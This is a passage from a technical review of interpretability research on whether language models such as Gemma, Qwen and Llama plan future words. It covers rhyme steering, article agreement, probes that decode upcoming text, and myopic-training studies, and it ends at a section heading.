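The same doubt applies to Gemma's line break. Maar and colleagues examined Gemma2 9B with a sparse autoencoder, which is related to the transcoder but breaks the residual stream itself into features. One feature responds to words that rhyme with "night". It is also active on the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not on the one after the second, when no further rhyme is due. Steering at the line break with the difference between this feature and one for "-eep" produced the new rhyme in 832 of 1,000 lines. A comparable feature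 in Llama 3.1 8B was not especially active at the line break, which is consistent with the failure of steering there. This is good evidence that Gemma prepares a rhyme at the line break, but the feature represents a sound.

Ma and Rui's probes predicted the rhyme word itself, but this may not show that the model had chosen a specific word. Their main measure counts a probe as correct if the word is among its top five predictions. If a model tends to use common rhymes, a probe that detects only the rhyme sound would often meet that standard.

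Isolating the planned word requires holding the rhyme sound fixed. Maar and colleagues tried this in an appendix with "night" and "light". Claude wrote 20 couplets for each word, with first lines that strongly suggested it. The researchers kept only the first lines that the tested model completed with the intended word at least 80% of the time, which left a handful for each word. They used these to build a steering vector at the line break, then applied it after a different first line, "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". Across 500 samples, steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B.

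Since both words fit the rhyme, the vector must have carried more than the sound, but it may not have carried a specific word. First lines that lead naturally to "night" are probably about darkness or sleep, and a vector that moved the new poem toward those themes would also make "night" more likely. Maar and colleagues say this and similar experiments suggest that planning for specific words may emerge as models get larger. Two models, one new prompt and a handful of training lines are weak evidence for such a trend.

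Jacopin tested three smaller models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-0.6B, by injecting a feature for a single word, such as "around", at the line break and letting the model write the whole next line. In the Gemma and Llama models, the new line often opened with the injected word, but the injection didn't make the word noticeably more likely to end the line in any of the three. These features directly promote their word as output, so the test could have missed a plan stored in another form.

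The question-answering experiments by Maar and colleagues provide better evidence for specific targets, because the answers are particular nouns. The researchers paired nouns that take "an" with nouns that take "a", such as "eye" and "heart", and built a steering vector for each pair from 13 questions per noun. Steering at the end of a question about the eye made "heart" a more frequent answer, though with questions this specific, it was still far less frequent than when the question asked for it. In all 23 models, the article also tended to change from "an" to "a" before the noun appeared.

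The vector might have changed only the article, which would then make a matching noun more likely. The researchers tested a similar possibility in Gemma3 27B, using questions such as how many of 7 keys are left after 4 are lost. The model normally continues "Now there" with "are 3". Steering it towards questions whose answer is 1 produced "is" in 93% of samples and the answer "1" in 58%. When they typed in "is" instead of steering, the model never answered "1", so the steering must have affected the answer as well as the verb.

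That was a favourable case. Across all the test questions whose answer was 3, steering changed the number to 1 only 9% of the time. Steering in the opposite direction changed "is" to "are" in about half the samples but never changed the number to 3. One would expect this if the vector carried only the difference between singular and plural.

Maar and colleagues nevertheless call implicit planning "a universal mechanism", present in models from 1 billion parameters up. Their definition permits this because planning a rhyme sound is enough, even if the model hasn't chosen a word. In every model, they could change the rhyme by steering, the second lines led up to it more often than chance, and the article ("a" or "an") matched the steered answer.

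Of these three results, steering at the last word is the weakest evidence of planning, because it would also work on a model that improvises. The regeneration and article tests do show preparation, but it may begin only a word or two ahead. All models seem to adjust the next few words to fit a coming rhyme or answer. Direct tests on open models have so far produced little evidence for the stronger claim that they choose a particular rhyme word before starting the line, as Haiku appears to do.

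## Do models write towards the word they have planned?

Large enough models write towards a planned word when it is two words ahead and the word before it depends on it grammatically. The evidence that they do this over a whole line of verse is much weaker, and the two main studies of open models reach different conclusions.

Hanna and Ameisen began with grammar, where failing to look ahead can cause a clear error. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", to fit "accountant". They tested five models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, so that the models would differ mainly in size.

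### "An" because of "accountant"

The test set contains 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an". Each prompt gives one completed example before the unfinished description, to get the model to name the thing described.

All five models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a", so their recall for "an" (the share of "an" cases they got right) was zero. Recall was higher at 4 billion parameters, higher again at 8 billion, and above 80% at 14 billion.

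For each prompt, Hanna and Ameisen drew an attribution graph to find what led the model to choose "a" or "an". In the accountant case, features for accountants are active in the 14-billion-parameter model on the word "is". They activate features that promote the noun, starting with "acc", and these in turn activate features that raise the probability of "an". The accountant features appear to represent accountants in general, with no special role in planning. The description also leaves little choice of target, so a plan can exist here without any preference among targets.

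To test this path on the whole set, they needed a rule for finding such features automatically. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active on the prompt's last token and either promoted the planned word or had that word in five of the ten texts that activate it most. Where a model had written the right article, they set these features to zero, and where it had failed, they multiplied them by five. With z for a layer's original feature values and z′ for the altered ones, the change they added to the feed-forward layer's output was

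$$\Delta = W_{dec}(z' - z), \qquad z'_i = 0 \;\text{ or }\; z'_i = 5z_i \;\text{ for planning features}$$

Zeroing the features made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made a missing "an" much more likely. On prompts that call for "a", neither intervention had much effect. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment on the same number of randomly chosen active features. Zeroing these occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them didn't help.

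The difference between "an" and "a" makes sense if "a" is the default. It is the more common article in English, and even models with hardly any planning features write it correctly. Without the features for "accountant", the model falls back on "a", which is wrong. It does the same without the features for "biologist", but there "a" is correct. The planned noun changes the article only when it requires "an". The "a" prompts, which make up more than three quarters of the set, therefore can't show whether a model planned.

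Boosting the planning features also worked in the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, although these models often get "an" wrong. When they fail, far fewer planning features are active than when they succeed. These models seem to already have the path from the planned noun to the article, but can't yet activate the noun reliably.

### Overlapping vectors and stored phrases

The effect might be a coincidence, since the vector that an accountant feature adds to the residual stream could point partly in the direction that produces "an". Combined with a general push towards some article, this would be enough to produce "an" without any step that fits the article to the noun. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features again while freezing all the others, so that only the direct effect on the output remained. Zeroing the planning features then did less harm, and multiplying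 them by five lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. Most of the effect must therefore pass through later features, such as those for saying "an".

They also boosted the planning features while the models continued fragments from TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories. The models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it. This is further evidence against a direct overlap. But it also suggests that an active noun feature isn't enough by itself to make a model write words that lead up to the noun, and that it may have this effect only where an article is already due.

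Another objection, which is harder to test, is that the model may store "an accountant" as a single phrase, like a long word that the tokeniser has split in two. Writing "an" would then involve no more planning than writing the first half of a word. Hanna and Ameisen reply with prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model should write "is" because the answer is 1, and "is 1" is unlikely to be a stored phrase. On 360 such prompts, every model could produce "are". Models below 8 billion parameters mostly failed to produce "is", while the larger ones always got it right. Zeroing and boosting again worked, but only on the "is" prompts.

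The small models could do the arithmetic but had trouble with "is" because they didn't use the answer to choose the verb. When the researchers typed in the wrong verb, the models still gave the right number, which produced sentences like "there are 1 dog".

The "is" prompts answer the phrase objection well, with two reservations. First, boosting the planning features directly, with everything else frozen, had somewhat more effect here than in the article task, so overlapping vectors may explain a little more of the result. Second, in the larger Qwen models the verb also influences the number. After a wrongly typed "is", the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters tended to answer 1 whatever the sum. In a similar experiment, Maar and colleagues took a steered answer of "1" as a sign of planning because Gemma3 27B never gave it when they merely typed "is". The same inference would not be safe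 for Qwen.

Chinese has a third kind of agreement. A measure word goes between a number and a noun, and its choice depends on the noun, roughly as in English "two loaves of bread". Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences that call for different measure words, then replaced the planning features active on one sentence with those from another. The measure word changed to match the new noun in 20% to 52% of cases, rising with model size. The direct effect alone was about half as large. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that some measure words are so close in meaning to their nouns that the noun's features promote them directly, but ten sentences are too few to draw further conclusions.

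In Spanish, where "el" or "la" has to match the noun that follows, the experiment mostly failed to find planning. No model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, few planning features were active, and changing them had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to Qwen's weaker Spanish. They conclude that models learn to plan one common task at a time and have no general planning mechanism.

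### Couplets: a late look back

For the couplets, Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if words that only share a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page", count as rhymes. After a line ending in "where vows take root", it wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit", while the smallest model wrote "And where the stars are born, they sing".

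They traced up to 100 successful rhymes per model back to their causes. In one couplet, "Fury burns where calm once stayed" is followed by "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". About halfway through the second line, features that respond to the approaching end of a line of verse become active in the 14-billion-parameter model. These features direct attention to the end of the first line, where other features mark the line ending, and the model copies the "-ayed" sound from there. The sound features then stay active until the model writes "laid".

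Interventions support this order of events. When the researchers multiplied the near-the-end features by five early in the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens too soon. Sometimes the models kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Multiplying the same features by minus five reduced rhyming to below 20% on couplets that these models had originally rhymed every time. Suppressing the end-of-line features on the first line reduced rhyming similarly, though the verse stayed fluent. These results show how the models time the rhyme, but the circuit does not require them to have chosen a word at the start of the line.

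To look for planning directly, Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line. They multiplied the original features by −3 and added those from a couplet with a different rhyme at seven times their normal strength. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of lines, or up to 60% if a shared vowel also counts as a rhyme. The steering may have been incomplete because the rule for finding rhyme features misses many of them. It misses them because Qwen represents "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant.

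Ma and Rui patched the last word of the first line in Qwen3 and found a similar increase with model size. The patch changed the rhyme in 1% of lines at 0.6 billion parameters, 15% at 1.7 billion, 42% at 4 billion and 63% at 14 billion. Hanna and Ameisen call such control over the rhyme forward planning, though the rhyme could also be controlled in a model that improvises.

Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. In the larger models, the steered line diverged from the original earlier than a second random sample did. To test whether the changed words suited the new rhyme better, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the steered line and had the model fill it in. They kept the first line in view and the steering on. The new rhyme appeared about equally often after either version, so the changed words had not made it more likely.

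They then switched the steering off. The models produced the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases after the steered words, compared with nearly 100% after the original words. This difference may not show that the original words led up to the original rhyme, because the researchers had selected couplets that the model rhymed successfully, so the figure for the original words was bound to be high. The 60% is also no worse than the 14-billion-parameter model's ordinary rhyming rate.

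### Planning for a short phrase

A few of the 14-billion model's couplets had more promising features, which were for one particular word rather than a sound and were active shortly before the model wrote that word. For example, a feature for saying "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night".

Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features on fragments of TinyStories, which did not call for a rhyme. In one story, a girl saw a cat and followed it. With "night" boosted, she "saw a cat in the night" instead. With "dream" boosted, the models often wrote "recurring dream" or "American dream". The researchers counted an output as a full success if it contained the boosted word, was coherent up to that word, and included earlier words adapted to fit it. Claude judged coherence, and its judgments matched human labels in 80% of a sample. People judged whether the earlier words had been adapted.

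Larger models adapted their wording more often, but even the 14-billion-parameter model met all three conditions in only 10% of cases. The results also depended heavily on how strongly the researchers boosted the features. Hanna and Ameisen think the features may work by promoting familiar word sequences that end in the target. That raises the stored-phrase objection again, since "in the night" could easily be one stored item. Here they have no equivalent of the "is" prompts to answer it.

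### Why the two couplet studies disagree

Maar and colleagues found signs of backward planning in the couplets of all 23 models they tested. Those included several Qwen3 models, so a difference in models can't explain the disagreement. Both studies had a model fill in the missing last word of its own second line, but under different conditions.

| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
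| First line | Removed | Kept |
| Steering while the model fills in the last word | Off | On, towards the new rhyme |
| Rate compared | Intended rhyme | New rhyme after the steered line |
| Baseline | Other rhyme families | New rhyme after the original line |
| Counted as a success | Any word with the rhyme | Any word with the rhyme |

The two tests can give different results for the couplet about the brick house. The steered ending, "enduring sun and rain", would pass the test by Maar and colleagues. Under Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, the model would also have to complete the line it had begun without steering, "enduring every", while they steered it towards "-ain". If it wrote "strain", the two versions would score the same, even though "sun and" clearly leads up to "rain".

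With the first line removed, the test is easy to pass because a shared topic may be enough. A first line ending in "night" is likely to lead to a second line about stars, which may well end in "light" even if the model never prepared the rhyme. The steered lines reduce this worry because their first line belongs to a different rhyme family, but the average over many "-ight" lines used for steering could still carry some of those lines' usual themes.

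Hanna and Ameisen's version has the opposite weakness. It detects preparation only if the new words make the rhyme easier for a model that already has the sound available. Many phrases can end on several rhymes, so useful preparation may leave no measurable difference. Failed steering could also hide preparation. Even in the larger models, about 60% of steered lines didn't reach the new rhyme, and there is no reason to expect those lines to lead up to it. If the comparison included them, they would have diluted any effect.

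The two results are therefore compatible, provided that open models adjust only the last few words of a line to the coming rhyme.

Unlike these two tests, which accept any rhyme, a third requires a particular word. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) look for features that promote a later word, then suppress those features at an earlier position. They count this as planning only if the suppression changes the next word and at least one other word on the way, and the planned word disappears. Given the carrot line, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met these conditions. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last position, so the researchers concluded that the model had improvised.

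The same model sometimes passed the test on short Python exercises. In one, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python numbers 1. Suppressing a feature for "1" made the model close the bracket instead of writing a comma and specifying the element. The comma made sense only because more code was to follow, much as "an" made sense only because "accountant" was to follow.

This test would miss a plan that specifies only a sound. It can also mistake damage for a lost plan, because it requires the words in between to change but doesn't require them to lead to the target. In another exercise, Nainani and colleagues traced the "2" in a mathematical formula to a first-layer feature on the word "find" in the prompt. Suppressing that feature made the model write a different, incorrect function. The model is unlikely to have worked out part of the formula at that word, in its first layer.

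For couplets, a simple change to the test by Maar and colleagues would give a clearer answer. Researchers could cut the second line three or four words before its end, so that the prompt no longer includes "sun and", which makes the rhyme easy to guess, and see how often the model still produces that rhyme.

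## If future text can be read from activations, was it planned?

Future text that can be read from activations was not necessarily planned. Researchers can use a model's activations at the end of a prompt to predict roughly how long the answer will be, what it will be about and sometimes a particular word in it. But some of this would be predictable even if the model planned nothing, because the prompt largely determines the answer.

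Attempts to predict later tokens from a model's activations on ordinary text go back at least to *Future Lens* (2023), by Pal, Sun and colleagues. According to Nainani and colleagues, it showed that a simple linear probe could predict likely tokens four positions ahead, but only from some of the model's layers. Pal and colleagues didn't call this planning, as Hanna and Ameisen point out, but later researchers have used the word more freely.

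### Predicting an answer from its prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, 2025) looked for six properties of a whole answer in the activations that a model computes before writing any of it. They chose properties that the answer's first word doesn't reveal.

| Property | What the model had to do | What the probe predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | Follow an instruction | Number of tokens |
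| Reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem step by step | Number of steps |
| Character choice | Continue a story with a new animal | Which of four animals |
| Multiple-choice answer | Explain first, then choose | Which of five options |
| Answer confidence | Analyse a hard question, then choose | Whether the choice was correct |
| Factual consistency | Discuss a claim, then take a position | Whether the position matched the facts |

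Dong and colleagues used four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the base version of each. The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, and the researchers reported results for the best combination of layer and probe size. Predicted lengths and step counts correlated with the true ones, more strongly in the instruction-tuned models, and the other four probes beat chance. The probes also worked, less accurately, on a different dataset for the same task. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models did much worse than the probes. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and most of the tuned models did only slightly better.

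However, the researchers recorded some of the activations after the end of the prompt. To get more examples, they cut answers off a few tokens before the animal or the chosen option appeared, and recorded the activations there. By that point, the answer may be predictable from the text already written. A follow-up test partly addresses this problem. When the researchers applied the probes at successive points in the answer, accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end, so the activations at the start do contain useful information. They interpret the dip as word-by-word writing between an early plan and its completion. It could also mean that the information stays at the early positions and is retrieved through attention when needed.

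A bigger problem is that a model could hardly plan several of these properties. A model that gets a medical question wrong presumably didn't plan the error. A probe could predict the error by detecting hard questions, and predict the number of reasoning steps by detecting long problems. Dong and colleagues compared their classifiers with random guessing, which doesn't rule this out. A more informative comparison would use the activations of a second model that is given the same prompts but doesn't write the answers. If a probe on the second model did equally well, it would be detecting facts about the prompt.

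### Decoding the next paragraph

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the text of the next paragraph, rather than properties chosen in advance. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write a million short documents and saved its residual stream at the breaks between paragraphs.

They decoded these activations in two ways. In the first, which needs no training, they gave a fresh copy of the model a prompt containing only a paragraph break, replaced the activations at that break with the saved ones, and let the model continue. In the second, they trained a linear map from the saved activations to a SONAR vector. SONAR is a separate system that compresses text into 1,024 numbers and can turn such numbers back into text.

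An embedding model then rated how similar the decoded paragraphs were to the real ones. The score was 0.20 with no saved activations, 0.43 with the first method and 0.55 with the second. For comparison, the score was 0.50 when the model received the first five tokens of the real paragraph, and 0.82 when it regenerated the paragraph with the prompt and all the preceding text in view.

The decoded text usually matches the original's subject but not its details. A language model judge rated 76% of the SONAR paragraphs as at least in a related field, but only 3% as sharing moderately specific details with the original. The first method did worse on subject (43%) and better on details (15%). In one case, the real paragraph described a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto, while the SONAR version described a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne.

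One would expect this pattern if the activations mostly summarised the request. The prompts had the form "write an article with this title, covering these topics", so a model that had just processed one would already have information about the subject without planning anything. The baseline with no saved activations had no access to the request. A fairer baseline would predict the next paragraph from the prompt and the text so far.

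A further experiment shows that the activations at the break hold information about the next paragraph, not just a summary of the text so far. Pochinkov and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B to generate pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and ancient Mayan architecture, and applied the first method at each token around the break. Averaged over 20 pairs, similarity to the second topic was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. Because the activations hold little about the second topic even a few words before the break, Pochinkov and colleagues call the model relatively myopic.

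Artificial paragraph breaks gave similar results. When the researchers inserted a break five tokens before the real one, similarity to the second paragraph was 0.45 at the inserted break. The model seems able to work out the next topic when it reaches a break, without having prepared it during the first paragraph. But the effect varied a lot between tokens, and the researchers don't consider it general.

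They also tried to decode an outline of the whole document from the activations at the end of the prompt. About half of the decoded outlines matched the subject at least moderately, but only 24% shared even minimal details. An outline about *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, was decoded as one about "small-scale dinosaurs", and an outline about student loans ended by repeating "Increased Expenditure" line after line. Either this small model has no such outline or the outline can't be recovered with a linear map.

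### Why a predictable output need not be a planned one

Hanna and Ameisen describe two models whose output is predictable without planning. One always outputs the same token, and the other counts 0, 2, 4, 6. The counting model is closer to these experiments. At "6", it needs only the current number and the rule to write "8", and it doesn't have to represent 12 until it has written "10". A probe can still learn to predict the 12 three steps ahead from the activations at "6", but it has then learned how the model continues the sequence, not something the model has prepared.

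The objection applies to more than toy models. Dong and colleagues had their models always write the most likely token, which makes the answer a fixed function F of the prompt x. If g is the property of interest, such as length, then

$$g(y) = g(F(x))$$

so anything that preserves the prompt also preserves, in principle, everything about the answer. A powerful enough probe could recover the prompt from the activations and work out the answer itself. Finding information about the future in the activations is therefore no surprise. What matters is how easily it can be read.

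Dong and colleagues could reasonably reply that their probes stopped improving well before 128 hidden units, and that a network that small can't simulate a language model. But a small probe can still learn simple associations. If stories that begin at a pond tend to include a frog, the probe only needs to detect the pond to predict the frog. Pochinkov and colleagues raise the same concern about their own method, noting that a complex probe may infer a plan from correlations when the model has no plan.

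They nevertheless define a model as planning at the scale of a paragraph if information about the paragraph can be decoded before the model writes it. This definition makes planning easy to test for, and it is enough for some purposes. Someone who wants to stop a harmful answer before it appears needs a good forecast and doesn't have to know whether the model planned the answer. But the counting model also plans under this definition, and we can't infer from a successful forecast what would happen if we removed the representation behind it.

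Hanna and Ameisen checked this for the animal stories, using the patching experiment in which fewer than 10% of stories took on the other prompt's animal. They first repeated the probing. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the original models, they got F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer except the first, similar to the original results. A perfect F1 score is 1, and guessing among four equally common animals would give about 0.25. Two of the Qwen-3 models came close to 0.6, and the others stayed below 0.5.

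The patch at the last token of the prompt forces the first word of the new sentence to match the other story, which should, if anything, make the other story's animal more likely. But the animal stayed the same in more than 70% of cases in every model, so the models mostly didn't use whatever the probe detected at that token to choose the animal.

This is good evidence against the claim that the animal is settled at the last token of the prompt, but weaker evidence against planning in general. The patch had a larger effect on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the only model both studies tested, than on the others. The models could still attend to the story's opening sentence, so the choice could have come from another position, as the rhyme does in the Qwen and Llama models where Ma and Rui could decode it at the line break but not change it there. The experiment also covers only one of the six properties.

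The two experiments probably got different results because their prompts differed. Pochinkov and colleagues put saved activations into an otherwise empty prompt, where the model had nothing else to go on, and the activations could steer a whole paragraph. Hanna and Ameisen left the original prompt in place, and the activations hardly affected the choice of animal. Information that a model can use when it has no alternative may contribute little when the full text is available.

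### Measuring how far ahead the prompt reaches

A possible way round the trouble with probes is not to train one. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured instead how much two sets of activations have in common. They used mutual information, which for two variables A and B is

$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

If A and B are fair coin tosses that always agree, knowing one tells you the other, and their mutual information is one bit. If the tosses are independent, it is zero.

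Activations are far too large for direct estimates of these probabilities. The researchers therefore trained an auxiliary network to assign each set of activations one of a limited number of codes, from which it could roughly reconstruct the activations. They could then count how often pairs of codes occurred together. One code summarised the model's activations on the prompt from every layer except the last. Another summarised the final-layer activations that produced a given later token. To measure the planning horizon, they compared the first code with the second for tokens further and further into the output.

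They trained small transformers on two main tasks, continuing sentences from an artificial grammar and finding a path through a graph. In the graph task, the prompt listed the edges in random order, and the model had to write a route from node 1 to node 2, such as "1 11 8 2".

In the grammar task, mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens, while in the path task it stayed comparatively high. For paths of four nodes, the prompt's code was more informative about the second intermediate node than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to working backwards from the goal, as a person might in a maze.

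The counting model is a problem for this comparison too. If it starts from a different number each time, the starting number determines every later one, so mutual information would stay high at every distance and the model would appear to have an unlimited horizon. In the path task, the listed edges similarly narrow down the later nodes. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that there may be less uncertainty about the later node, and say they don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

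Their second measurement has a better control. Each graph contained two correct paths and an incorrect decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common. Taking only the cases that the model solved, they asked whether the prompt's code said more about the correct path that the model didn't write than about the decoy:

$$R = \frac{I(Z_{\text{prompt}};\,Z_{\text{unused}})}{I(Z_{\text{prompt}};\,Z_{\text{decoy}})}$$

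A model that treated the unused path like any wrong path should have a ratio near 1. For four-node paths, the ratio was 7.6 in models that found a correct path 92% of the time. For six-node paths, it was 1.45 in models that did so 60% of the time. Models that had learned to predict several tokens at once had ratios of 6.3 and 1.8, respectively.

So these models distinguish the unused correct path from the decoy, most clearly on the easier task. They may be comparing two plans, or they may mark every node that lies on some route to the goal, in which case the second route would be left over from the search. Researchers could test which is happening by suppressing the chosen path and seeing whether the model switches to the other, as Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from "rabbit" to "habit".

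### Requiring the future word to make a difference

Nainani and colleagues build an intervention of this kind into the test that Gemma-2-2B's carrot couplet failed, in which suppressing a feature for a later word has to change the words on the way and remove that word. To decide which later words a feature encodes, they take the direction w that it adds to the model's activations and pass it through the unembedding U. The feature encodes the future token t if t is among the K tokens that this direction promotes most:

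$$t \in \mathrm{TopK}(U\,w)$$

When a feature encodes a future token t but matters only immediately before t, this is called improvisation. The counting model should fail the test for planning, since no feature for 12 needs to be active when the model is at 6.

To avoid mistaking repetition for planning, the researchers also leave a case undecided if the future token already appears in the prompt. This is sensible, but it leaves many programming cases undecided, because the prompt often contains many of the words that the solution will use.

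Testing every feature of Gemma-2-2B at every position would take over 40 million interventions for a prompt of 100 tokens. The researchers therefore first find the 20,000 to 30,000 feature activations that best explain the next token, keep those that encode a later token, and suppress them in groups. They tried this on 60 short Python exercises that the instruction-tuned model had solved, and found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. The other 36 got neither label, so the results are weak evidence of how common planning is.

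In one of the clearer cases, the model writes code to find the largest number that a list of digits can form. Its solution begins by sorting the list with "digits.sort", and a feature that promotes "sort" is already active just before the first line of code. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model began with "max_num =" instead, never sorted the list and failed the exercise. The model normally writes "digits" first because it is about to sort the list and has to name it. Since that name comes from the prompt, "digits.sort" is also less likely than "an accountant" to be a stored phrase.

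Other cases are harder to judge because the suppression was strong enough to break the model. In one, the model repeated "the" over and over. Nainani and colleagues excluded such outputs but had no fixed threshold for what counted as nonsense.

They then gave the 24 classified exercises to the base version of the model, before instruction tuning. It solved all 11 of the improvised ones and 7 of the 13 planned ones. They conclude that tuning refines a planning ability that the base model already has. But the planned exercises may simply be harder, and the tuned model's perfect score doesn't rule this out, because the exercises were selected from those it could solve.

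In the exercise on tetrahedral numbers, the base model had features promoting the "2" of the correct formula, but also features promoting a minus sign, and it wrote an incorrect formula with a minus sign. When the researchers suppressed the minus features, it wrote the correct formula. The tuned model planned only for the "2". Tuning apparently changed which target determined the output, which could reflect a general preference for correct code or a change to one association about one formula. Comparing the two models on many exercises with competing targets would help distinguish these explanations.

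## Why would next-token training produce planning?

Training a language model to predict the next token can also teach it to prepare for later tokens, because of attention. Later positions read what the model computed at earlier ones, so when a prediction late in a text is bad, training also adjusts the earlier computation.

Suppose that every training text has three tokens, such as "12 squared 144" or "7 squared 49". At "12", the model has to predict "squared", which is easy because that word always comes next. At "squared", it has to predict "144". Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights as the model uses them at the first and second tokens. (They are the same weights, but it helps to keep the two uses apart.) The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts, is

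$$L = \ell_1(\theta_1) + \ell_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

The second prediction depends on θ₁ because, at "squared", the model attends to "12" and uses what it computed there. Training finds out how to change the weights from the gradient of the loss:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \frac{\partial \ell_1}{\partial\theta_1} + \frac{\partial \ell_2}{\partial\theta_2} + \frac{\partial \ell_2}{\partial\theta_1}$$

The last term encourages the model to start working out 144 at "12". This helps at the next position, where the model may not have enough layers to fetch the 12 and then square it, but it doesn't help predict "squared". *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that both kinds of training signal pass through the same vectors, so each vector has to support predictions both at its own position and at later ones.

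Storing 144 early isn't planning as Hanna and Ameisen define it, because "squared" would come next anyway, just as "is" would come before "Austin" anyway. The gradient from later tokens can explain why a model prepares early, but not why it would choose the words in between to suit a later word.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tried to measure how much models prepare in this way. They use the term pre-caching for computing something that only later tokens need. In their alternative explanation, which they call breadcrumbs, whatever helps most with the next token also happens to help with later ones, even without any training signal to prepare for them.

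To separate the two, they removed terms like ∂ℓ₂/∂θ₁ from the gradient. A model trained this "myopic" way can still attend to earlier positions, but training never adjusts what it computes there to improve later predictions. The difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, called the myopia gap, estimates how much pre-caching helps.

They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. At each position n, the model receives a random number x and a switch z, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. It has to output

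$$y_n = z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n$$

With the switch off, the model only repeats the current number. With the switch on, it needs the sines of the previous ten numbers, which is much easier if it has already computed each sine at that number's position. Two-layer transformers learned to do this. With p at 0.3, the ordinary model had a loss of 0.003 and the myopic one 1.03, close to the 1.26 a model would get by always answering zero. The ordinary model pre-cached even with p at 0.01, when there is a 90% chance that no later position will use a given sine.

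On ordinary text, the gap was small. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on texts of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a model without access to earlier tokens. The myopic model therefore achieved about 94% of the ordinary model's improvement from context. Another model, trained only to predict the next token but given access to the ordinary model's stored vectors, reached 3.26. Preparing for later tokens therefore seems to reduce the ordinary model's accuracy on the next token very little.

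Wu and colleagues then compared models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap grew with size, and they suggest that larger models plan in a way that small ones cannot. But myopic training started from ordinary pretrained models, so it had to undo features they already used. The gap may have grown only because larger models had more of these features to lose.

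A myopia gap can also arise without planning. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, give the example of induction heads, which continue a repeated phrase. Induction heads work only if the model has recorded, at each token, which token came before it. This record is often useless for predicting the next token, so myopic training does not encourage the model to make it. Making the record isn't planning, because it only stores information about earlier text.

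### Where a feature's training signal came from

Rofin and colleagues add a third explanation for features that don't help with the next token, which they call circuit sharing. A model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns because it is useful in one place also appears where it is useless. In a small transformer trained on the board game Othello, they traced how the model learned to represent squares that had no effect on the next legal moves. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both made a measurable contribution, but the next-token signal did not. A feature for a later word could also be present at a line break only because the same weights are useful elsewhere.

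Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny language models on children's stories. The myopic models had a loss of 3.29 and the ordinary ones 2.53, a gap of 0.76. This is six times the gap in GPT-2, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pre-caching grows with model size. Part of the difference may come from the method. Wu and colleagues let later predictions train the weights that read the earlier vectors, whereas Rofin and colleagues blocked that signal as well. Grammatical features were about as easy to decode from the myopic models as from the ordinary ones, so a failure to learn simple syntax doesn't explain the gap.

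For Gemma 2 2B, they couldn't repeat the training. Instead, they removed one feature at a time at position i and measured how much each later prediction changed, written d:

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

A high Q suggests pre-caching, because the feature matters more for later tokens than for the next one. Many features with extremely high or low Q involved code or formal structure. The researchers then trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five positions further ahead. It relied less on the high-Q features than on the others. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs and conclude that look-ahead doesn't come from implicit planning.

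A breadcrumb can be part of a plan, so that conclusion goes too far. Qwen-3's accountant features, for example, help predict both "an" and the noun that follows. People who write "an accountant" have usually chosen the noun before the article, so a model that anticipates the noun will predict the article better. The ordinary next-token signal is enough to teach this kind of backward planning. But if the "rabbit" feature at the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku does not help predict the next word, "His", then pre-caching or circuit sharing would have to explain it.

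### How teacher forcing can prevent planning

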